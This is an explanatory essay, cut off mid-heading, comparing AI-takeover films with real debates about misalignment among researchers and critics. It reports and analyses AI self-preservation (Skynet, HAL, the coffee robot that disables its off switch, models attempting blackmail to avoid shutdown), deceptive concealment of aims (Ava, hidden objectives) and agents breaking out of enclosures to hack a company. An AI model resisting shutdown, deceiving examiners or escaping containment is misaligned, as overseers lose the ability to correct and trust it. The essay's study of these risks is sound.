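In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL knows the real purpose of the voyage, which is to follow up a sign of alien life, and has orders to hide it from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL's job is also to give the crew accurate information, so it cannot fully obey both instructions. The film only hints at this conflict, but Clarke's novel and the sequel, *2010* (1984), explain it. HAL then reports a fault in a part that turns out to be working. An identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake, and the astronauts agree in private to disconnect it, but HAL reads their lips.

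AI researchers would call the first part of this a problem of conflicting objectives, because the makers gave HAL two goals and never settled which should take priority. That explains the false report better than it explains the killings, which begin only when HAL learns of the plan to disconnect it. By then HAL also has the instrumental goal of staying switched on. It tells the astronaut it has locked out that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise, and it can't complete the mission if he pulls out its memory.

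The match with real research is weakest on HAL's state of mind. *2010* treats HAL's response to conflicting orders as something like a nervous breakdown, while Kubrick said in an interview that HAL had an emotional crisis because it couldn't accept evidence of its own fallibility. A machine can mishandle conflicting orders without either. It could also do so without violence, by following one order and neglecting the other, or by freezing, as Asimov's mind-reading robot does.

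The American government builds Colossus to prevent war, and it does so by threatening to fire nuclear missiles at anyone who disobeys. When technicians try to disarm the missiles under cover of routine maintenance, Colossus notices and detonates two of them in their silos.

Researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming, which means meeting the stated objective in a way that its designers didn't want. Wiener's literal-minded magic fails in the same way. The President wanted peace and assumed that he would still be President, but nobody wrote the second part down. Peter Turney, a Canadian AI researcher, thought that the novel behind the film presented "a plausible scenario". His paper *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991) discusses ways in which people might control a machine cleverer than they are, including threatening to destroy it. They would have to watch it constantly,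 and because it could outwit a human guard, another equally clever machine would have to do the watching. Turney compared this to trusting wolves to keep one another away from the sheep. The machine might also copy itself onto other computers, which would make it hard to destroy. In *Colossus* the machine threatens the people, and its threat is much more effective because they can't copy themselves or move to another planet.

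The film gives Colossus more power on its first day than researchers describe any system having. It has sole command of the missiles and sits inside a mountain where nobody can reach it. Specification gaming can happen in any system with a badly written objective, but in most of them somebody can correct the objective and start again.

The first *Terminator* film explains little about how the defence computer Skynet turned on people. The second, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), sets out the events, which Kellman and Bahr (2026) summarise in *James Cameron tried to warn us*. The military removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at a "geometric rate", and becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet attacks Russia so that Russia will strike back at the United States, and three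 billion people die.

A machine is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, is not corrigible, because it stops the people who try to switch it off. Researchers take this scenario seriously because staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning that it helps a machine achieve its other goals.

Those who see the films as a warning are much less impressed by the machines' self-awareness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, dismisses Hollywood's "spontaneously evil machine consciousness" as "just silly". He thinks the trouble would come from a machine that was very good at achieving something other than what we want. Even if Skynet had not become self-aware at 2:14, it would still have a reason to resist being switched off if that meant failing at its task. The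 exterminations are harder to explain this way. Staying switched on might require Skynet to stop a few operators, but it spends the following decades hunting survivors, and the war it starts must have ruined many of the power stations and factories it needs. The Terminator films don't use the Singularity Institute's less personal reason why an AI might harm everyone, which is that people need scarce resources it may have other uses for.

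In *Ex Machina*, Nathan, who owns a search engine, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house to judge whether his robot Ava is conscious. Ava asks Caleb whether he is attracted to her and whether he wants to be her friend. She causes power cuts that stop the cameras, and during them tells him not to trust Nathan. When Caleb learns that Nathan means to replace her, he secretly changes the door locks so that she can get out, but she leaves without him.

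Researchers use the terms deceptive alignment and scheming for a machine that behaves as its examiners want in order to reach a point where it no longer has to. Geoff Brumfiel, a science journalist who discusses the film in Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow's *Cineplexity*, says that in its last moments you realise you don't know what the AI has been thinking the entire time. Examiners face the same difficulty, because an unfriendly machine that wanted to pass a test would behave as well as a friendly one.

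But Ava's case is unusual because Nathan wanted her to manipulate Caleb. He had chosen Caleb for his loneliness, and the real test was whether she could use him to escape. She did, and Nathan's mistake was to assume that he could stop her afterwards. She also has the motives of any prisoner who expects to die, and the film gives her a face that most audiences want to trust. A company testing a language model has some advantages over Caleb. It can put many copies of the model in different situations and compare what they do, although this helps less if the model can tell that it is being tested.

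### James Cameron's argument

James Cameron, who directed and co-wrote *The Terminator*, has described the film as a warning. In July 2023, CTV News asked him about the researchers who had recently warned that AI might threaten humanity. He said he shared their concern and added, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* treats this as a joke, and it probably was partly a joke, but Cameron followed it with an argument.

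Cameron advised looking at who is building AI and why. Companies build it to win markets, which he called "teaching greed", and armed forces build it for defence, which he called "teaching paranoia". He considered weapons the biggest danger. Each side would build them because it believed the other would, and the race would escalate as the nuclear one did. Computers would eventually fight the whole battle, too fast for people to intervene or de-escalate.

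In October 2024, Cameron sent a video message to a robotics summit in Washington about artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can (Wolters, 2024). According to the summit's host, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), he expected a country to connect such an AI to weapons about ten minutes after an adversary did. In August 2025, he told *Rolling Stone*, as The A.V. Club reports, that the time for decisions about nuclear weapons might become so short that only a superintelligence could handle them. He said people might be wise enough to keep "a human in the loop", meaning someone who has to approve the decision, but noted that human mistakes have already brought us close to nuclear war. He also wondered whether superintelligence might be the answer to the other threats we face.

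By late December 2025, James Cameron was more interested in morality. On a podcast reported by Tamasco (2026) in *James Cameron says the 'fundamental issue' with putting guardrails on AI*, he said that alignment is supposed to keep a superintelligence on the side of human good, but that people can't agree on anything about what is good for them.

The argument about speed seems to be his best. Wiener made it in 1960, and it doesn't depend on the machine wanting anything. Two automatic systems that respond to each other in milliseconds could start a battle that neither government had chosen. The line about greed and paranoia is more memorable but weaker. A model learns whatever its training rewards rather than inheriting its owner's motives, and a greedy company may find that a polite, helpful assistant sells best. The company's motives matter indirectly, because they affect what it rewards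 and how long it spends on testing.

He conflates two problems in his point about morality. People disagree about what an AI should value, and somebody will have to decide. But getting an AI to pursue any chosen aim is a separate problem that would remain even if everyone agreed. Skynet is also a poor example of moral disagreement, since no major religion or political party supports killing three billion people.

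Kellman and Bahr doubt that Cameron meant the 1984 film as a warning, and repeat the story that the idea came to him in a fever dream. Cameron told a Dubai audience, according to Gulf News' *James Cameron at Megacampus Dubai*, that the film came from a dream about a chrome skeleton emerging from a fire. The image came first, but he then had to explain where the skeleton came from. His explanation, a military computer with control of nuclear weapons, is much closer to his present worry than the image was.

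Some of James Cameron's admirers think he no longer heeds his own warning. In September 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, which makes software for generating images and video, and SlashFilm's *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History* suggests that he should watch his own film again. That is a fair complaint from someone worried about artists' jobs, but it has less force against his warnings about AI in weapons, because a person can consistently want cheaper special effects and oppose automated nuclear war.

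### When a possible plot is a warning

Even if all four of these failures could really happen, that doesn't make the films warnings. A meteorite could hit a cinema, but a film about one wouldn't help the people inside. A useful warning has to identify a cause that somebody can act on. It should also concern something reasonably likely, which a story can't establish by itself.

The first *Terminator* does badly on this test. Kyle Reese, the soldier from the future, explains the catastrophe with "They say it got smart." Sarah Connor can do nothing about that except try to stay alive. In *Westworld*, faults spread through the park's robots like a disease, and the technicians never discover why. One of them admits that computers designed some of the robots and that nobody knows exactly how they work, which would have been a good reason to keep guests out of the park.

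*Terminator 2* is a better warning because it gives Skynet an inventor. Miles Dyson is developing the processor that will make Skynet possible, and Sarah goes to his house to kill him. She can't bring herself to do it, so the heroes blow up his laboratory with his help. "How were we supposed to know?" he asks her. SlashFilm imagines the heads of AI companies saying the same one day, but Dyson has a better excuse than they would, because his work relies on a chip from the wreck of the first Terminator, which came from the future. The robot also mentions in passing that the military took human decisions out of strategic defence. That is the useful cause to warn about, because a government can refuse to do it.

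The sequels make even this look pointless. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the war comes anyway, and the robot says it was inevitable. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have prevented Skynet, but a different AI has taken its place. Because a series needs its villain back, these films end up suggesting that prevention doesn't work, which defeats the purpose of a warning.

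*Colossus* is probably the best warning of the four. Everything that goes wrong follows from avoidable decisions that we watch people make. They could have tested the machine before giving it the missiles, required a person's approval before it acted, or left themselves a way in. *Ex Machina* also offers a practical lesson, since Nathan works in secret, drinks heavily, and has no colleague with the authority to tell him to stop. *2001* soundly advises against ordering a machine to deceive the people whose lives depend on it, but someone who has seen only that film might miss the point.

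The arms race that Cameron describes is a cause people can act on, but no government can end it alone. Brumfiel compares it with nuclear weapons, whose builders, he says, all knew that they were a bad idea and were afraid that somebody else would build them. That is too sweeping about the builders, but it shows how someone in an arms race can believe the warning and still carry on. In a CNN interview that Slashdot quotes, Cameron said that "the only way out is through", using our intelligence, our curiosity and our command of technology. That gives a defence minister little to act on, but more specific steps exist. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that human beings should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the decision that the generals in *Terminator 2* hand to Skynet.

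## The view that the danger is real but the films picture it wrongly

Many of the people who worry most about AI takeover dislike having it compared to *The Terminator*. They agree with the film's director, James Cameron, that people could lose control of AI, perhaps for good. But they think people who learned about the danger from films will watch for the wrong things, such as an angry machine or a robot with a gun, and will feel safe if they see neither. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute behind the "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign, told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about it.

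### Hatred, awakening and metal bodies

The most common complaint is about the machine's motive. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) reviewed the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He concluded that nearly everyone who had written seriously about the risk rejected the film version, in which machines spontaneously turn hostile, and expected the harm to come from the machines' indifference.

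Yudkowsky's usual example is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In the version that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes, it "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it could turn into paperclips. It has no reason to spare you, since that would mean fewer paperclips. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds in Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares* that malice is no easier to put into a machine than benevolence. A machine that hated us would have to care about people in particular and want them to suffer. Developers who can't reliably make a machine care about our welfare are unlikely to make it want our misery by accident.

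This argument is convincing about machines but a little unfair to the films. HAL, Colossus and VIKI have no grudge against anyone. *The Matrix* fits the complaint better, because one of its programs calls humanity a plague.

Films also tend to date the danger from the moment a machine becomes self-aware, as Skynet does at 2:14 in the morning. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, doubts that there will be such a moment. He told Stone (2025), for *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, that machine intelligence develops unevenly and so may never cross a single threshold. He also thinks an AI could threaten everyone without being self-aware. A model trained in virology could help a terrorist create a pandemic. In theory, it could also devise the weapon on its own, especially if it treated people as obstacles.

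Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence need not be conscious (*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). To plan, a machine needs a good picture of the world and a way to compare possible actions. A chess program has both within its game, presumably without feeling anything. In *Ex Machina*, Caleb mistakenly spends his visit trying to find out whether Ava is conscious, when he most needs to know what she will do once the door is open.

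Skynet and VIKI are both computers, but on screen they do most of their damage through humanoid robots. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that software could do harm without robots. An AI on the internet can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, and it can get people to do the rest by paying, tricking, blackmailing or asking them, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back, although it hadn't been trying to recruit anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. They don't rule out robots, which an AI could hack or a company might put under its control.

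Bodies may matter more after a takeover than during one, because an AI that killed everybody would still need something to repair the power lines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR says that AI able to sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. If Lee is right, an AI would have to keep some people alive, such as electricians, to keep running.

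### A fair fight, and a machine that shows its hand

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and with nothing to replace it. He thought this might be much more probable than a human victory over robot soldiers, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A film needs both sides to have a chance, so its superintelligence can't be far more capable than the humans. Stuart Armstrong mocks this in a story reproduced in *followup on terminator*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the story, a Terminator machine-guns a university IT department to destroy a program on a laptop. Before it can fire the last bullet, a message appears on the screen offering to help its master.

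Soares's best guess is that a true superintelligence could take over within a week, but he allows that it might need three years. One commenter on the forum imagines everyone dropping dead at once from a toxin delivered by undetectable drones, though this is as much a story as the films' chrome skeletons. The contest would surely be more one-sided the further ahead the machine was. People might well beat an AI that was only slightly cleverer than they are and had few resources.

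Soares says he can predict the outcome but not the path to it. He compares himself to the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and could have foreseen nuclear weapons without knowing that America would build them by 1945. The comparison is fair up to a point, but physicists could test a chain reaction on a small scale before anyone built a bomb, and it is less clear what small test would settle the argument about superintelligence.

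The fifth distortion is timing. Skynet attacks as soon as its operators try to shut it down, and the NS-5s glow red when they turn on people. A machine that expected people to stop it would do better to hide its aims until they no longer could. Such deception is part of what worries Bengio, who says in Goldman's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (2026) that systems trained to achieve outcomes can develop hidden objectives and learn to mislead their users.

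Eden counts *Ex Machina* among the more rational films about AI, and its robot, Ava, does keep her plan hidden. But hiding a plan takes skill. AI models in tests have already tried blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and the testers noticed. People may therefore get early warnings from machines that are not yet good at concealing what they are doing. The worry is that the warnings would stop because the machines had become better at hiding, and that people would wrongly conclude the machines had become safe.

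### Yudkowsky's argument about fictional evidence

Correcting these five errors would make the films more accurate, but Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that even accurate films would be a bad place to start thinking about AI. He had found that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the people he spoke to began with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating a story as if it were a record of real events.

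Yudkowsky's main reason is that a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome a 60% chance and another 40%, but a novelist has to choose one. He parodies a story that tries to keep the probabilities, in which the hero boards an alien spacecraft with a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword, a 20% chance of an iron crowbar, and a 45% chance of a black discus. The characters may not know what is going on, but the author has to fill in every detail, down to the colour of somebody's earrings.

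He also thinks that most of the error comes from the choice of question. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each bit can halve the number of possibilities. Picking one future out of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones would take 100 bits. If you already had 98, only four futures would be left, and two more answers would identify the right one. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is acting as though they already had the first 98 bits, when those bits came from a screenwriter. Whatever answer they reach, they have skipped the work of deciding which futures deserve attention.

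Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat *The Terminator* rather like something that happened on another planet, though he doesn't claim they take it as fact. When he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", they reply that this led to nuclear war in the film. He admits to doing the same himself. When somebody cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a reason to doubt brain implants, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was making excuses for a fictional character.

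The argument is sound against using films as evidence, but it doesn't rule out using them as illustrations. The "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign used *I, Robot* this way, and anyone can check its reasoning without finding VIKI realistic. Yudkowsky would probably answer that people rarely consider the reasoning alone, and that they also remember the marching robots and start to ask who would win.

### Why a better story can be a worse forecast

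The essays that Yudkowsky wrote in those years, which the website Read the Sequences collects, include the point that extra detail can make a scenario sound more plausible while making it less probable. The rule behind this is

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*)

The second factor can't be more than 1, so adding *B* can never raise the probability. The following table builds up something like the plot of the *Terminator* films. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

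| Scenario | Chance of the new detail, given everything above it | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tries to seize control of the world this century | | 10% |
| It is a military system | 30% | 3% |
| It has just become self-aware | 20% | 0.6% |
| It starts a nuclear war | 25% | 0.15% |
| It hunts the survivors with humanoid robots | 10% | 0.015% |
| The survivors win | 10% | 0.0015% |

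The full story has a chance of about 1 in 67,000, yet it is easier to believe than the first line alone. The military's involvement explains where the missiles come from, and self-awareness seems to explain why the machine would use them. In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who sounded like a political activist. More than 80% of people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller.

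Detail doesn't always have this effect. In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that spelling out the cases that make up an event could make it seem less likely, particularly when people could easily have thought of those cases themselves. People found the longer description harder to take in and treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely. So the missiles might make Skynet more believable to a viewer while the other details make it less believable, and many people do find *The Terminator* silly.

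They can then make the opposite mistake. Someone who decides that the full story is absurd is right about the bottom row of the table, but the top row is still 10%. Ruling out time travel and chrome skeletons barely changes the chance that an AI takes over in some other way.

### How Yudkowsky, Soares and Russell put it now

Yudkowsky and Soares now warn in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, also on their book's website, that science fiction can mislead both people who assume it is true and people who assume it is false. Their example is H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which described atomic bombs. Wells got the details wrong, since his bombs burned for days. In 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging him to build such a weapon before Germany did. Roosevelt could have dismissed the idea as science fiction, but he set up a committee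 on uranium.

They conclude that in the vast majority of cases we should ignore fiction and think about the technology itself. The bomb is an awkward example for that advice, because Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932, a year before he thought of the chain reaction. The novel gave him no evidence that a bomb would work, but it may have helped him see what the physics could lead to. Yudkowsky and Soares don't entirely avoid fiction either, since one chapter of their book tells a story about how a takeover might happen. By the arithmetic above, that exact story is very unlikely to come true.

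*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* describes two errors. The first is to think of an AI as if it were human, which films do constantly. The second is to think of it as a mere machine, which once led people to say that a computer could never draw a beautiful picture. Someone who has just learned not to expect a jealous robot can easily make the second error and conclude there is nothing to worry about.

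Stuart Russell, who called Hollywood's evil machine consciousness silly, presents the danger of misalignment less dramatically in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He would rather build machines that are never quite sure what people want, because that uncertainty gives them a reason to let people correct them. VIKI lacks that reason because she is certain she knows what people want. The reviewer in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* could imagine his mother reading Russell's book and nodding along, whereas Bostrom's earlier book on superintelligence was openly weird. Yudkowsky and Soares think any honest account will sound weird, because a world with smarter-than-human machines would be weird.

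### Yoshua Bengio changes his mind

Bengio criticized the Terminator films before he came to share this view. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in 2019, he told BBC News in *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs* that the films paint a picture "really not coherent with the current understanding of how AI systems are built". He said that superintelligence was very far off and might be impossible, and that the best systems of the day couldn't have controlled the body of a mouse. His main objection then was that the films focused on the wrong danger, since he was more concerned about people abusing AI, for example in surveillance and war.

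Bengio had probably already read Russell's argument, because he reviewed a draft of *Human Compatible*. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he says he understood the argument intellectually but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem frightening.

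When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked, and GPT-4 showed clear progress in reasoning, apparently without any new principle. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, began to read about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also writes that he often thinks about his grandchild, who was 20 months old.

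Bengio changed his mind because he saw machines become more capable, not because of a film. His fear of losing control came from an argument he had read years earlier, which became urgent once such machines seemed close. One expert's change of mind doesn't prove that the new view is correct, and Bengio says his thinking probably still has biases.

Since then he has become more hopeful. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of work at LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025. He wants to build a "Scientist AI", trained to understand the world and give truthful answers with honest probabilities. It would have no goals of its own, so it would have nothing to hide, and it could help to supervise AIs that act. He admits that few others who worry about catastrophe share his confidence. He also recognises the practical difficulty that companies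 make their money from AI that acts.

### "AI risk is like Terminator!"

A pseudonymous writer called skluug, who claims no relevant expertise, thinks that researchers should stop correcting people who mention *The Terminator*. The writer was responding to a 2021 podcast in which the host asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was "for real". Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like that, and that films about robots who develop a deep loathing for humanity had made the subject seem ridiculous. skluug would have answered yes, apart from the time travel, because the film's premise and the real worry both rest on the same two claims, that we may build AI more powerful than we are and that it may not share our goals.

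skluug's best point is that the loathing isn't in the film. Skynet attacks to protect itself, which is close to what the researchers say they fear. As for the fair fight, skluug accepts that a superintelligence would probably give people less of a chance, but says the honest description would then be "worse than Terminator".

skluug also answers a Vox article that said an AI disaster would be creepier than the film. The article drew on scenarios by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in one of which AI systems seek influence. It took influence to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he counted control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

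skluug suspects that researchers deny the resemblance because they are afraid of sounding crazy, and thinks the denial wastes something valuable, since nearly everyone already understands the idea of machines turning on people. An expert who tells them they have misunderstood, and then describes machines killing everybody, will only confuse them.

After other forum users objected, skluug used *followup on terminator* to withdraw the original post's claim that the denials were "fundamentally dishonest", since whether one thing is "like" another is largely a matter of judgment. One commenter pointed out that busy engineers and officials may stop listening to anyone who seems to have got the idea from a film. Another said that the films make the danger seem to come from androids, when it comes from intelligence. skluug called this the most glaring flaw in the post, because people who hear "yes,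 like Terminator" will picture a robot treading on skulls, when they should picture researchers working on a technical problem.

Aryeh Englander, another commenter, found that the comparison made the risk feel more real to people, who easily set aside the time travel. Englander had often repeated the complaint that Skynet was nothing like the real concern, then watched *Terminator 2* and was embarrassed to find that it wasn't far off. This is one person's experience, and a different commenter sensibly suggested testing the competing messages on audiences.

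Piper was wrong about Skynet's motive, and skluug is right. The critics have the better case on what to do about the danger, because the heroes of these films mostly survive by fighting robots, which doesn't show anyone how to make an AI safe. A short answer could say that the worry about control is real and that the robots are mostly there for the audience.

skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids to show that films can help. The news covered a comet hitting Jupiter in 1994. In 1998, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about objects on course to hit Earth, drew a lot of attention. Around the same time, the search for dangerous asteroids won lasting support from both major American parties, and the search has since achieved much of its aim.

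The example does show that a film needn't be accurate to be useful, since *Armageddon* sends oil drillers into space to blow up an asteroid. But a real impact came first, and Ord says only that the films "coincided" with the support, so it is hard to tell how much they added. Asteroids are also an easier cause, because astronomers can find them with telescopes and calculate their paths, and no company profits from increasing the danger. As skluug acknowledges, Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks. Skluug also joked that the closest the AI problem had come to political influence was Arnold Schwarzenegger's election as governor of California, though *The Terminator* had been out for nearly forty years by then.

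## The view that the films point at the wrong danger

Two kinds of critic say that robot-uprising films point at the wrong danger, but they agree on little else. Some, like the computer scientist Yann LeCun, think machines are very unlikely to take over, and that people fear it largely because they have heard so many stories about it. These critics are mostly hopeful about AI and see no reason to slow it down. Others, like the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, think AI is already hurting people. They complain that stories about killer robots draw attention away from biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs, and make AI companies' products look flatteringly powerful. LeCun's claim about takeover and Gebru's claim about distraction are independent, so either could be true even if the other is false.

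### Why would a clever machine want to rule?

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador explained why in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They complain that science fiction treats the survival drive almost as a law of nature, so that any sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, probably including ruling the human race.

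Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but that ability doesn't supply the goal. In animals, the goals came from natural selection, which favoured creatures that survived and bred. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and cleverness helped them win rank, so we are used to seeing intelligence and ambition together. AI systems never went through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

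Other clever animals support the point. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same argument in a passage in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016). He says that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and asks why even superhumanly clever robots would want to depose their masters. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* applies this criticism to *Ex Machina*, whose robot also has a humanlike drive to survive.

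The argument works very well against *R.U.R.*, where Radius's ambition seems to come from his superior brain, but less well against HAL, Colossus and VIKI, who are only trying to do their jobs. Zador and LeCun cite Asimov's First Law to show that a machine can serve whatever goals we give it, but the example is unfortunate because VIKI rebels while serving that law.

If Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't make a machine ambitious, it presumably doesn't make a machine care about our values either. By contrast, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told an interviewer in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her among the leading sceptics.

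### The robot that fetches the coffee

The usual reply to LeCun is that staying switched on is an instrumental goal, so a machine can resist being stopped without any wish to dominate. Stuart Russell's example in *Human Compatible* is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do while switched off. Swoboda and colleagues point out that keeping its present goals is another instrumental goal for a machine, since with new goals it would stop working towards the old ones.

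A little arithmetic makes the reply clearer. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and that there is a chance *q* of somebody switching it off on the way. It can disable its switch before it leaves, which costs it some time and lowers its score by *c*. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to score 1 − *q*. If it disables the switch, it can expect 1 − *c*. So a robot that only wants the highest score will disable the switch whenever

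*q* > *c*

If the robot has a 5% chance of being switched off and disabling the switch lowers its score by 0.01, it expects to score 0.95 by leaving the switch alone and 0.99 by disabling it. It disables the switch because that score is higher, and fear, rank and testosterone play no part in the calculation.

An engineer's obvious fix is to subtract points for touching the switch, and any penalty above 0.04 would work here. But the robot could also lock the kitchen door or talk its owner into taking a nap, and somebody has to think of each of these in advance. LeCun's confidence seems to rest on fixes of this kind. The Korean article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park Ji-eun, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can adjust language models to keep them from giving dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building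 a jet.

Still, the reply does not show that robots would take over, as they do in the films. A robot that disables its off switch has escaped control in one kitchen. It would go on to take over only if people stood in its way on a much larger scale and it was able to beat them. LeCun may therefore be right that a takeover is unlikely, even if he is wrong that a machine needs an instinct before it resists us.

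Hinton has given a weak version of the reply and a better one. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience that a chatbot had tried to avoid being shut down, and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". This is the error Zador and LeCun complain of. When the magazine asked him about it, he gave the better version, that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realise it needs to survive. The article adds that the researchers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, told it that nothing else mattered, and explained how it might copy itself to another server. Such an experiment can show that a machine with an overriding goal may protect itself, but not how often machines acquire such goals without being told to.

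### LeCun in 2026

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun still says he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He is also unconcerned about recent incidents, such as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he says, blaming the badly designed enclosures meant to contain them.

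LeCun is very likely right that the agents had no wish to dominate anyone. They had broken out to search the internet for answers to a test. But that is close to what the coffee argument predicts, since they went through a barrier that stood between them and their task. LeCun calls such incidents totally preventable. Better enclosures would probably have prevented this one, but he and Hinton disagree about whether people can keep building enclosures good enough for cleverer machines.

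In Seoul, LeCun said that AI taking over the world is only science fiction. He argued that today's systems aren't clever enough, and that because AI improves gradually in many fields, no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and rule us. This is a fair criticism of the Skynet story, in which nuclear war comes three weeks after the system's launch, but it applies less well to a gradual takeover like that of Asimov's Machines.

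LeCun does expect machines to match us in every field eventually. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares them to research assistants who may be better scientists than the person directing them, and says "we will still be their boss." So he thinks machines will outdo people in ability, but people will stay in control. He also compares the relationship to a professor's with a doctoral student, but notes one difference, which is that the student is meant to become independent. A student also has reasons to cooperate that nobody has to design, such as wanting a degree.

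### Old myths

In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen traces the fear that our technology will rise up and destroy us from the Greek myth of Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill us a category error because, he says, AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, not a living being with motives from evolution.

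Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, puts more of the blame on Hollywood. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that exists mainly because films have bombarded everyone with it for years. He thinks highly of the technology and has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already be here. But he compares the danger to the risk that aliens might land tomorrow and wipe us out.

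Andreessen and Kaplan may well be right about why the fear comes so easily, although *Frankenstein* is a better precedent than Prometheus, since the fire he stole never turned on anyone. But the origin of a fear doesn't settle whether it is justified. People told stories about plagues long before they knew about germs, and the danger was real. The strength of the coffee argument doesn't depend on whether anyone has made films about robots.

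Another weakness of the comparison with aliens is that nobody is paying to bring them here. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, answer a similar joke, that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, by pointing out that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already putting huge resources into more capable AI.

### Pinker and the statement against Anthropic

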